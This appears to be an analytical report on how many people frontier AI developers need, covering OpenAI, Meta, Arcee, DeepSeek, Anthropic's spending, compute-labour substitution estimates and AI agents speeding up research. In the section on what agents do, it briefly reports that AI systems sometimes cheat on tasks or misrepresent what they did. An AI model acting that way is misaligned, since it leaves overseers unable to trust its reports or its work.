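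Research at OpenAI depended heavily on individual initiative. When French-Owen asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, although the company later began making them. OpenAI had three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, before it chose to launch one. Each team decided for itself what to build, so he found about half a dozen software libraries for jobs such as managing queues. The main codebase also broke more often than he expected.

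This duplication wasted effort, but it spared teams from waiting for a central committee. When the Codex group needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, ChatGPT managers lent it two the next day. French-Owen also found that good research managers were rare and extremely valuable, because they could connect many separate efforts into one larger training run. These managers also had to deal with researchers' tendency to ignore problems that seemed boring or already solved. Much data work is unglamorous, so it may not get done at a developer that lets everyone choose their own projects.

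OpenAI built Codex in seven weeks with about 17 people: eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager. They were a product team rather than a core model team, although they fine-tuned a model for editing code. French-Owen acknowledges that they relied on other groups at OpenAI for computing infrastructure, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) and human data. They were also senior people inside a company of 3,000, and a start-up of 17 would have had to build or buy much of what they used.

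### Meta's small group

Meta reorganised its AI work around a small group in 2025. According to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026), the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A group within that division, TBD Lab, took on the company's large language models.

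In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) quotes Wang explaining to staff that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would have more responsibility. According to a CNBC report cited by R&D World, people familiar with the division described it as bloated and said researchers and product teams were competing for compute. Zuckerberg had told investors in July that he wanted more compute for each researcher.

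The cuts fell on Meta's long-established research unit FAIR and on teams for AI products and infrastructure, while TBD Lab, the group training Meta's main models, lost nobody, according to Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). Meta was still recruiting for TBD Lab. The cuts reduced the number of people outside the core team who could compete with it for chips or take part in its decisions.

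In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first language model. *Muse Spark* (2026), a report by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gave the model 52 on a combined index of intelligence, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released a year earlier. Maverick did not reason at length before answering, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the reorganisation. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic remained ahead, and Muse Spark's performance as an agent did not stand out.

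By September a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 62 and ranked third, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use that version at the time. Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder, in October and reported leading results on tests of agents, memory and coding. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder a score of 44 in November on a revised index, so the lower score doesn't mean Meta's models got worse.

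It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the smaller group, because Meta had also hired expensive researchers, rebuilt its training software and opened a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits teams across the company for the model. Meta also put more people on data. According to Weiss, a unit created in March 2026 pulled in engineers to help collect data, work that some of them found mind-numbing, and the repeated changes left staff feeling whiplashed. Meta's experience fits the idea of a small group making decisions while many others supply data, but it doesn't show that this arrangement caused the results.

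### What large organisations do better

A large developer can pursue several ideas at once. If each idea has a 10% chance of working, a developer that tries ten unrelated ideas has a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, provided it has enough chips for all of them. Some ideas also take years, and a small team with a release to finish can rarely spare anyone to work on them. McGrew said that OpenAI was already working on models that could use a computer before Anthropic's founders left, long before either company had such a product.

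Large organisations can also employ specialists, while a team of ten can't have its own experts in model personality, chip software, medicine and dozens of languages. McGrew said that a model's personality needs sustained human effort, and that the people who do this work well are often product managers or people with a deep understanding of human nature, rather than researchers by training.

The third advantage is that others can cover for people who are away or leave. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, there is a 65% chance of losing at least one. One of the people on OpenAI's early computer-use project went to Anthropic, and another stayed and developed the Operator agent, which would have been harder if only the person who left had understood the work. A long training run also needs someone on call day and night. If nobody should be on call more than one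 week in four, a developer needs four people who can repair the training software.

### Choosing a size and checking it

These constraints suggest a rough size for the group that makes the final choices. Suppose it covers architecture, data mixture, optimisation, training software, evaluation and post-training. Two people for each area, plus two more for training software so that four can share on-call duty, makes 14. That group has 91 pairs, and if each pair spends an hour a week coordinating, each person spends 13 hours a week on it. With three people in each of the other five areas, the group grows to 19 and coordination takes each person 18 hours a week.

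A deciding group of about 12 to 20 people is a sensible starting point for a large developer, though this is a judgement based on assumed numbers, not a research finding. The rest of a core model team of 100 or more can work in smaller teams, each with a contact in the deciding group. A project that repeats a known method can manage with far fewer people, as Tülu 3 suggests.

A manager can then watch for signs that the size is wrong.

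| What to look at | Sign of too many people | Sign of too few people |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A small change to the data mixture needs several meetings | One person decides, and nobody else knows enough to object |
| Experiments | People wait for chips | Chips sit idle because nobody has prepared the next run |
| Contributions | Teams lobby to include work that doesn't improve the model | Useful work on data goes undone for months |
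| Test results | Nobody can tell whose change caused a problem | People see strange results but have no time to investigate |
| Absences | Several people must approve a repair, and each waits for the others | A run stops when one engineer is on holiday |

Any of these can have another cause. Chips may sit idle because of faulty hardware, and a team may reasonably accept a few duplicated prototypes in order to work faster. An outsider can learn more by asking who approved the last change to the data mixture, how long it took, and who would have decided if that person had been away.

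A developer whose team seems too large may not need to cut jobs. If too many people take part in final decisions, a manager can move some of them to data or evaluation, where the work divides more easily. If experiments are waiting for chips, the developer can buy more computing power or run fewer projects. Hiring is the usual remedy for a team that is too small, but if a large run is only weeks away, postponing it or reducing its scope may be better than training newcomers during the run.

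## What small teams can build and what larger staffs add

In 2025 OpenAI recorded a discussion between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who built GPT-4.5, its very large new model. One engineer estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Business Insider reported that Altman said GPT-4 had taken hundreds of people. But in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the recording, Altman's remark about hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort" refers to GPT-4.5.

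If the notes are right, the two figures describe different models, so they don't measure how much easier the same job has become. GPT-4 was still a big project, and OpenAI credited about 280 people for it, including legal and communications staff.

The estimate also applies only to reproducing a known model. Matching the best models of perhaps six months or a year earlier is harder, and building a model better than any that exists is harder still. Small teams can reproduce known models, and a few trail the best models by a moderate distance, but there is much less evidence that small teams can surpass them.

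### What five to ten people would inherit

An OpenAI team retraining GPT-4 would start with software that other people had built for a bigger job, training GPT-4.5. That model needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the company had to train it across several. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the software behind GPT-4 could not have trained GPT-4.5, in a remark transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. The newer software could easily handle a run the size of GPT-4's. The team could also use chips whose faults engineers already understood, whereas new hardware fails often in its first months.

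A team retraining GPT-4 would also have better tools for finding faults. OpenAI built systems that help engineers tell a broken chip from corrupted data or a mistake in the training code. During the GPT-4.5 run, one fault caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to ignore. Engineers voted on the likely causes of several strange symptoms, and the fewest votes went to the real cause, a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library they used for training. Fixing it resolved symptoms that had seemed unrelated, and a team retraining GPT-4 would not have to find it again.

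Much of the saving would come from knowing what works, because people repeating GPT-4 could skip most of the experiments. For GPT-4.5, by contrast, OpenAI began preparing about a year before the training run. The team did several very large trial runs to reduce risk, checked whether each change still helped as models grew, and improved its methods for predicting a large model's results from small ones. OpenAI had also learned to test models on its internal code, which it knew was absent from the training data.

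Judgement is harder to pass on than code. One member of the team, asked how often a run looked bad and then turned out to be fine, guessed about half the time. Ten people who had been through such a run would have some idea of when to stop it and when to wait, which ten newcomers with the same code and chips might lack. Outsiders can learn a good deal from published methods, but they would have to acquire this experience themselves.

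The estimate leaves out a large amount of earlier work. If, for illustration, 200 people spent two years on a model and its tools, they put in 400 person-years. Ten people who then repeat the model in six months put in five. A manager who plans for five person-years without having the results of the earlier 400 will run out of time. The estimate probably also leaves out post-training, safety review and the work of serving customers, because the discussion was about pretraining.

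### How close small teams have come

Arcee AI, a company of about 30 people in San Francisco, is the best-documented recent example of what a small team can build. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee had previously specialised in post-training other developers' models. It released its first pretrained model, with 4.5 billion parameters, in July 2025 and started on Trinity Large straight away.

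The whole effort cost $20 million, including salaries, data and storage, and produced four models in six months, according to the company's account in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking is the rare powerful U.S.-made* instead attributes the entire $20 million to the final run, which used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days. That is about 1.6 million chip-hours, so the run would have cost more than $12 per chip-hour. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $8 million, and the two smaller Trinity models perhaps $3 million more. Arcee's account therefore seems more likely.

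Arcee, a 30-person company, had help from two other companies, though. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 individual authors, 16 from Arcee and seven from Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters. It also credits a team at DatologyAI, which curated all the pretraining data and generated more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic text. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, described DatologyAI as almost an extension of Arcee's own research team.

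Arcee also based its network's layout on one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and adapted an open-source training program. It chose Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, partly because another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had used it to train a good model, Kimi, although nobody had published a comparison of Muon with the standard method at that size.

The Trinity Large team still had to develop new methods for some problems. The model sends each token to a few of its 256 specialised subnetworks, or experts, and early runs became unstable during attempts to balance the load among them. The team wrote a smoother rule for adjusting the load. It also found a better way to mix long documents into the training data and added it partway through the final run.

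A developer that sets out to match an existing model can fall behind within six months. Atkins said Arcee aimed to match the base version of GLM-4.5, which Zhipu released in mid-2025, because nobody could predict what the competition would look like by January. By then Zhipu had released two successors built on the same base. An early version of Arcee's Trinity Large scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 71.5% a year earlier, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two months before Trinity Large, scored about 92%. The Decoder reported that Atkins later called a version trained to reason the strongest open model from outside China "on many axes". That assessment comes from the company selling the model, and it leaves out Chinese models, Arcee's strongest open competitors.

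DeepSeek has come closer to the frontier with more people. It credited about 200 contributors to V3, the base model for R1. It pretrained V3 in under two months on 2,048 chips and put the cost of the official training at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. R1 appeared in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1, and came close to o1 on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and, speculatively, o1's at ten times that. It also warns that people have exaggerated how cheap R1 was.

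Moonshot is a less useful guide to staffing, but it shows how quickly training methods spread. Its Kimi model had about a trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Trinity Large. Within months, a company with 30 employees was using the same training method.

Ai2, the research institute behind Tülu 3, competes with smaller models. According to Epoch AI, its Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its scale on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, said that training a version with one billion parameters would take 128 H100 chips 11 days, or about 34,000 chip-hours. Many research groups could obtain that much computing power, but the resulting model would be far from the frontier.

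### The case for staying small

Atkins has called Arcee's approach "engineering through constraint", as VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* reports. Before Arcee began pretraining, it did its post-training on 64 H100 chips, and Atkins described the habits it learned from this as a gift. A team that can't test everything has to read other people's results closely and choose the few experiments most likely to matter.

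Small teams can also decide faster. Arcee spent about two months choosing an architecture and then committed to it. Lambert said Ai2 would have wanted serious evidence before adopting Muon, and Atkins replied that a company moving so fast had to make some big, educated bets. To limit its risk, Arcee left out two other new techniques, because too many changes at once would have made it impossible to tell which one had caused a failure. It also tried its methods on the smaller Trinity models first.

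The richest developers also have an economic reason to stick to proven methods, because a new method that fails wastes far more money in a very large training run than in a small one. A developer short of chips gains more from a method that saves computing power, and may accept more risk to find one. DeepSeek's methods include MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power.

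Judging small teams by their successes is misleading because failures attract less attention. If five companies each make an independent bet like Arcee's with a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds, and journalists will probably write about that one. Arcee's leaders openly acknowledged the risk. They had never pretrained anything like Trinity Large, and they spent close to half of the money the company had ever raised on it. A larger company can survive a failed run and try again.

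### Why a tenfold gap in computing power is hard to close

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether developers like these two could make up such a gap by finding better ideas, copying, or training on the answers of stronger models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it benefits the poorer developer more. If both sides find the same way to halve their costs, the richer one still has ten times the effective computing power.

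Poorer companies seem unlikely to have better ideas than richer ones. Testing a method takes experiments, and some methods, including the Transformer (the design behind nearly all modern language models), bring larger savings as models grow. Richer companies also pay more. Junior researchers earned around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap was still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, though Epoch AI concedes that discovering such ideas may not have needed much computing power.

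Copying can be quick. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's system scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But a follower still has to find out which details matter and then train its own model, and if the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Leaders can also copy, especially from developers that publish their methods. Copying hasn't removed the need for research either, since Zhipu and MiniMax still spent most of their R&D computing on work other than final training runs.

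Training on a stronger model's answers, loosely called distillation, has the best chance of narrowing the gap. About four billion tokens of R1's output were enough to give smaller models much of its reasoning ability. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the output of its Claude models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as were used from R1.

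However, smaller student models copy their teacher less well. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, its 32-billion-parameter student 62.1%, and its smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, 33.8%. Students can also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other tasks. The owner of the strongest model can keep it private or sell it only to selected customers. A model that has to act in many different environments needs to learn by trial and error, so its developer must still build those environments.

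Epoch AI concludes that distillation could reduce the gap several times over, but that developers with a tenth of the computing power "probably can't" compete at the frontier. It does not rule out that they could, particularly if someone finds another improvement as large as reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. Some of it comes from comparisons of model size and some from the amount of training data, and neither translates neatly into computing power.

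The argument is also about computing power rather than staff. The handicap affects any team that lacks chips, whatever its size, but not a small team with plenty of them, such as the group that trains Meta's main models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. That is 250 times Arcee's whole budget for Trinity Large and three other models, salaries included.

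### What a large staff adds at the frontier

A developer training a larger model than anyone has trained before has to solve problems that have no published answer. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI changed how its software saved and recovered the state of a run, connected several clusters, and dealt with faults it had never seen at smaller scales. Different groups worked on these tasks at the same time, and every group had to finish before training could go well. The designers of the model and of the computing system began working closely together six to nine months before the run.

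Large staffs also help because progress often comes in small steps. In the recorded discussion, the OpenAI team said that it was running short of useful data rather than computing power, and that it expected its models to learn more from the same data through gains of "10% here, 20% there". If the gains multiply, a tenfold improvement takes about 24 steps of 10% or 13 steps of 20%. Some won't work together, so a developer may need to investigate several times that number, and thirty people can't pursue 50 such projects at once while also training a model.

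A large effort can still disappoint. GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 times as much per input token as one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and Lockwood thinks it didn't justify the expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. Post-training methods soon improved. With those behind reasoning models, OpenAI could have reached the same performance by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. A company that had put all its staff on the larger run would have missed this saving.

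Research on scientists suggests why a large organisation might protect small groups. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used a measure called the disruption index, which works as follows for a paper:

- Count the later papers that cite it without citing any of its references. Call this number A.
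- Count the later papers that cite both it and at least one of its references. Call this B.
- Count the later papers that cite its references but not the paper itself. Call this C.
- The index is (A − B) / (A + B + C).

A score near 1 means that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means that they treated it as an addition to earlier work. Small teams tended to score higher, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so a preference for small groups among more original scientists could explain only part of it.

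Later work casts doubt on the size of this effect. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* (2025), showed that the index tends to fall as reference lists get longer, whether or not research becomes less original. A paper with more references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them, which raises B and C. After adjusting for such problems, they found only a small link between team size and disruption, and the link turned positive at about eight authors.

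Little of this carries over directly to frontier models. A paper's authors are not equivalent to a developer's staff, citations don't measure whether a model works, and most scientific papers require far less equipment. Small groups inside large developers are a more useful comparison. Eight authors wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, but they worked at Google and had its computers. Their example supports letting a few people pursue an unusual idea, but it doesn't suggest that a company of eight could have turned that idea into today's models.

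### What Anthropic spends on people and computing

Anthropic reported spending $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Personnel made up 26% of the combined total.

The company's headcount probably averaged around 3,300 over those six months, if it grew steadily between the two figures in its filing. On that basis, its annualized costs per employee were about $1.9 million for personnel and about $5.5 million for computing. The personnel figure may include shares as well as salaries, so it is not a guide to typical pay.

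Much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, and many of its employees work in sales or support, so $5.5 million a year is not the amount of computing each researcher uses. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that about 60% of the company's computing went to R&D. At that share, R&D computing would have cost about $5.4 billion in the first half of 2026, still well above the cost of the entire staff, most of whom are not researchers.

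At the average cost, 100 more employees for six months would cost about $96 million, or roughly 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing. If an important team at a developer like this is short of people, money alone is unlikely to be the reason. The shortage may also come from a lack of suitable candidates, a worry that newcomers will slow the team down, or the priorities of whoever sets the budget.

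Arcee may divide its budget in a similar way, though the two companies' budgets differ greatly in size. Assuming its 30 employees each cost $250,000 a year, six months of their work cost $3.75 million, or 19% of the $20 million.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

A company's split of spending between people and computing doesn't show whether it could have done as well with more researchers and fewer chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the choices that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They were mainly interested in what would happen if AI systems did the research, but the same calculation applies to hiring people.

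The estimated quantity, the elasticity of substitution, measures how strongly a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing, and the company responds by using about 10% more computing per employee, the elasticity is 1. Above 1, the company can replace one input with the other fairly easily. Below 1, adding more of one input is of limited use without more of the other. At 0, the company needs them in a fixed proportion, like drivers and buses.

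Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of computing. The elasticity, σ, is the slope of the line. The analysis used a separate constant for each company so that permanent differences between companies would not affect the result. It covered 27 firm-years (one company in one year each), although the periods listed for the four companies add up to only 25.

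The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing, a company uses 28% more computing per employee. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. The estimate suggests that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments or choosing more carefully which ones to run.

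But experiments also get bigger as models do. A test large enough to guide the design of GPT-2 may reveal little about a model that takes thousands of times as much computing to train. So Whitfill and Wu fitted another version, in which researchers need experiments near the size of the latest models. They measured the number of these experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. Each such experiment became more expensive over time, even though each calculation became cheaper.

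In this version, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in the economic model, but the margin of error easily includes 0. At 0, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would not speed up progress.

The gap between the two estimates is enormous in practice. Suppose a developer has a tenth of a rival's research compute and wants to match its research effort by hiring. Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort, with equal weight on people and computing, is:

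effort = (½K^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

We can calculate how many researchers the developer would need by setting the rival's computing, staff and effort to 1 and the developer's computing to 0.1. We assume equal weights for illustration.

| Elasticity | Basis of the estimate | Researchers needed, compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Research compute, all years | 2.5 times as many |
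| 1.49 | Research compute, 2020 onwards | 3.7 times as many |
| 0.89 | Research compute, with computing prices calculated differently | About 24 times as many |
| About 0 | Experiments near the size of the latest models | No number is enough |

The 0.89 figure is a serious problem for the more optimistic estimate. It comes from one of the paper's own checks, which changed only how computing prices were calculated. Whitfill and Wu call the result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 rather than above it, which means extra researchers are a poor replacement for chips. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to show whether the true figure is above or below 1.

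Both versions rely on weak data, because the headcounts include salespeople and support staff as well as researchers. The share of researchers tends to fall as AI companies acquire customers, so computing per researcher rises faster than computing per employee, and the figure of 2.58 may be too low.

Research compute is a bigger problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which means everything else took more than nine times as much, although they define a final run more narrowly. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticity would not change, but it would if the true ratio shifted over time.

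The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute most weakens the version based on large experiments, because it means the number of those experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which is part of the reason they report such a close fit, with 98% of the variation explained.

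Both versions assume that all employees are equally skilled and that companies could buy as much computing as they wanted at the going price. But chips have often been scarce, and a few exceptional researchers may matter more than a hundred average ones. The formula also omits the time people spend coordinating, so even 2.5 times as many researchers might not be enough.

The estimate based on large experiments is probably closer to the truth for decisions about architecture and pretraining data, where small tests can mislead. The more optimistic estimate is more plausible for work that needs fewer large runs, such as writing evaluations, cleaning data or building environments for post-training. For a particular team, whether people are waiting for chips or chips are sitting idle is better evidence than either estimate.

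## How AI agents change the number of people needed

Estimates of how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips have so far assumed human researchers. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks using tools such as code editors, now do part of this research. They let a developer do more research with the same staff, but the gain is much smaller than one would expect from the amount of code they write.

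### What the agents do

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Both sets of figures appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Anthropic and OpenAI staff. OpenAI says it uses agents in training, evaluating and securing future models. Google says AI helps, to varying degrees, with almost all work that involves code or technical design.

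The best AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. In some situations, they are also better than people at predicting which research ideas will succeed. But they sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

The most detailed outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic researchers described "signs of life"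 suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### Why the share of code overstates the gain

Suppose a research project takes one person 40 hours, half of them spent writing code. An agent then takes over 90% of the code.

| Work | Hours before | Hours with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the experiment | 8 | 8 |
| Writing code by hand | 20 | 2 |
| Instructing the agent and checking its code | 0 | 5 |
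| Interpreting the results and discussing them | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 27 |

The researcher works about 1.5 times as fast, although AI writes nine tenths of the code. Even if the agent wrote all the code instantly and without errors, the 20 hours of other work would remain, so the researcher could work at most twice as fast. A larger speedup would require agents to save time on choosing experiments or interpreting results.

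The amount of code is misleading too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Agents can write longer programs for the same job, and they make it easy to build things that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Some of that extra code is useful. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas.

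A faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole laboratory by the same amount either, because experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If every researcher worked 1.5 times as fast and research compute stayed the same, progress would be about 1.25 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress through labour alone would take the equivalent of 3.5 times as much labour. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but in any formula where experiments matter, increasing labour alone speeds up progress by a smaller proportion than the increase in labour.

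### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 may also make the later rise look larger than it was.

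Outsiders who follow only released models could miss a lasting acceleration in progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

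Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In the public version of an August report, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a 2x speedup in the private version and considered more than 2x plausible.

In informal Slack polls in October, staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, with an average estimate of about a 12-times speed-up from the company's strongest internal model. If that were true of all their work, Greenblatt's formula would give nearly four times the old rate of progress without any extra chips. The staff may have been thinking of the tasks that agents do best, or may have overestimated. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.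 Measuring how long whole projects take would be a more reliable way to tell whether agents save time.

### The size of an AI workforce

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many researchers' worth of work AI could do if it matched human experts. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for inference to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

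10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researcher-days every day. The number of tokens needed for one researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all of its inference capacity to run them, leaving none for customers.

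| Assumptions | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 20 million |
| Ten times as many tokens for a day's work | 2 million |
| A tenth as many tokens for a day's work | 200 million |
| Central estimate, with a tenth of the capacity given to research | 2 million |
| The same, with systems that cost 100 times as much to run | 20,000 |

Even the figure in the last row is nearly four times Anthropic's whole staff in September 2026. So if AI reaches expert level, the number of researchers it can replace is unlikely to limit a large developer.

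The supply of chips for experiments could limit how much AI researchers can do. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on R&D computing, close to the rate implied by Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026. That would give a thousand human researchers $10 million each for experiments and training runs, but twenty million AI researchers only $500 each. The AI researchers could use their share more carefully, but not each run the experiments that a human researcher runs now.

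### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its forecasts sharply in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI has raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. METR's two figures imply a similar multiplier. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the rise on a compounding scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

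The group stresses that this effect is much bigger than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, achieving it with the same research compute would take the equivalent of about 2.6 times as much labour.

All of the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

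Several methods give similar dates. Extending Anthropic's figures on automated work gives late 2027, and extending employees' self-reported speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's main model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated histories that match the 1.7 estimate.

However, these methods share much of their evidence, and several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. The group's model had also failed to predict the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both forecasts were too low, so their errors are no reason to dismiss the new forecast, but they do show how uncertain such models are. A board planning its staff for 2027 should prepare for rapid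 automation without cancelling the hiring it would need if automation came later.

### How computing could limit the gain

Tadepalli argues that METR gives AI too much credit for faster progress. If agents let researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips for those tests, and some of the faster progress then comes from the chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments can grow separately.

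If labour and research compute rise in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in Greenblatt's formula. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct effect, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. AI would then have raised the pace of progress to about 1.4 times its old level, rather than 1.7.

Which figure to use depends on the question. If the company bought the chips because agents made more experiments worthwhile, taking away the agents would remove both gains, so METR's higher share is fair. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a regulator considering a limit on research compute, who needs to know what the chips contribute.

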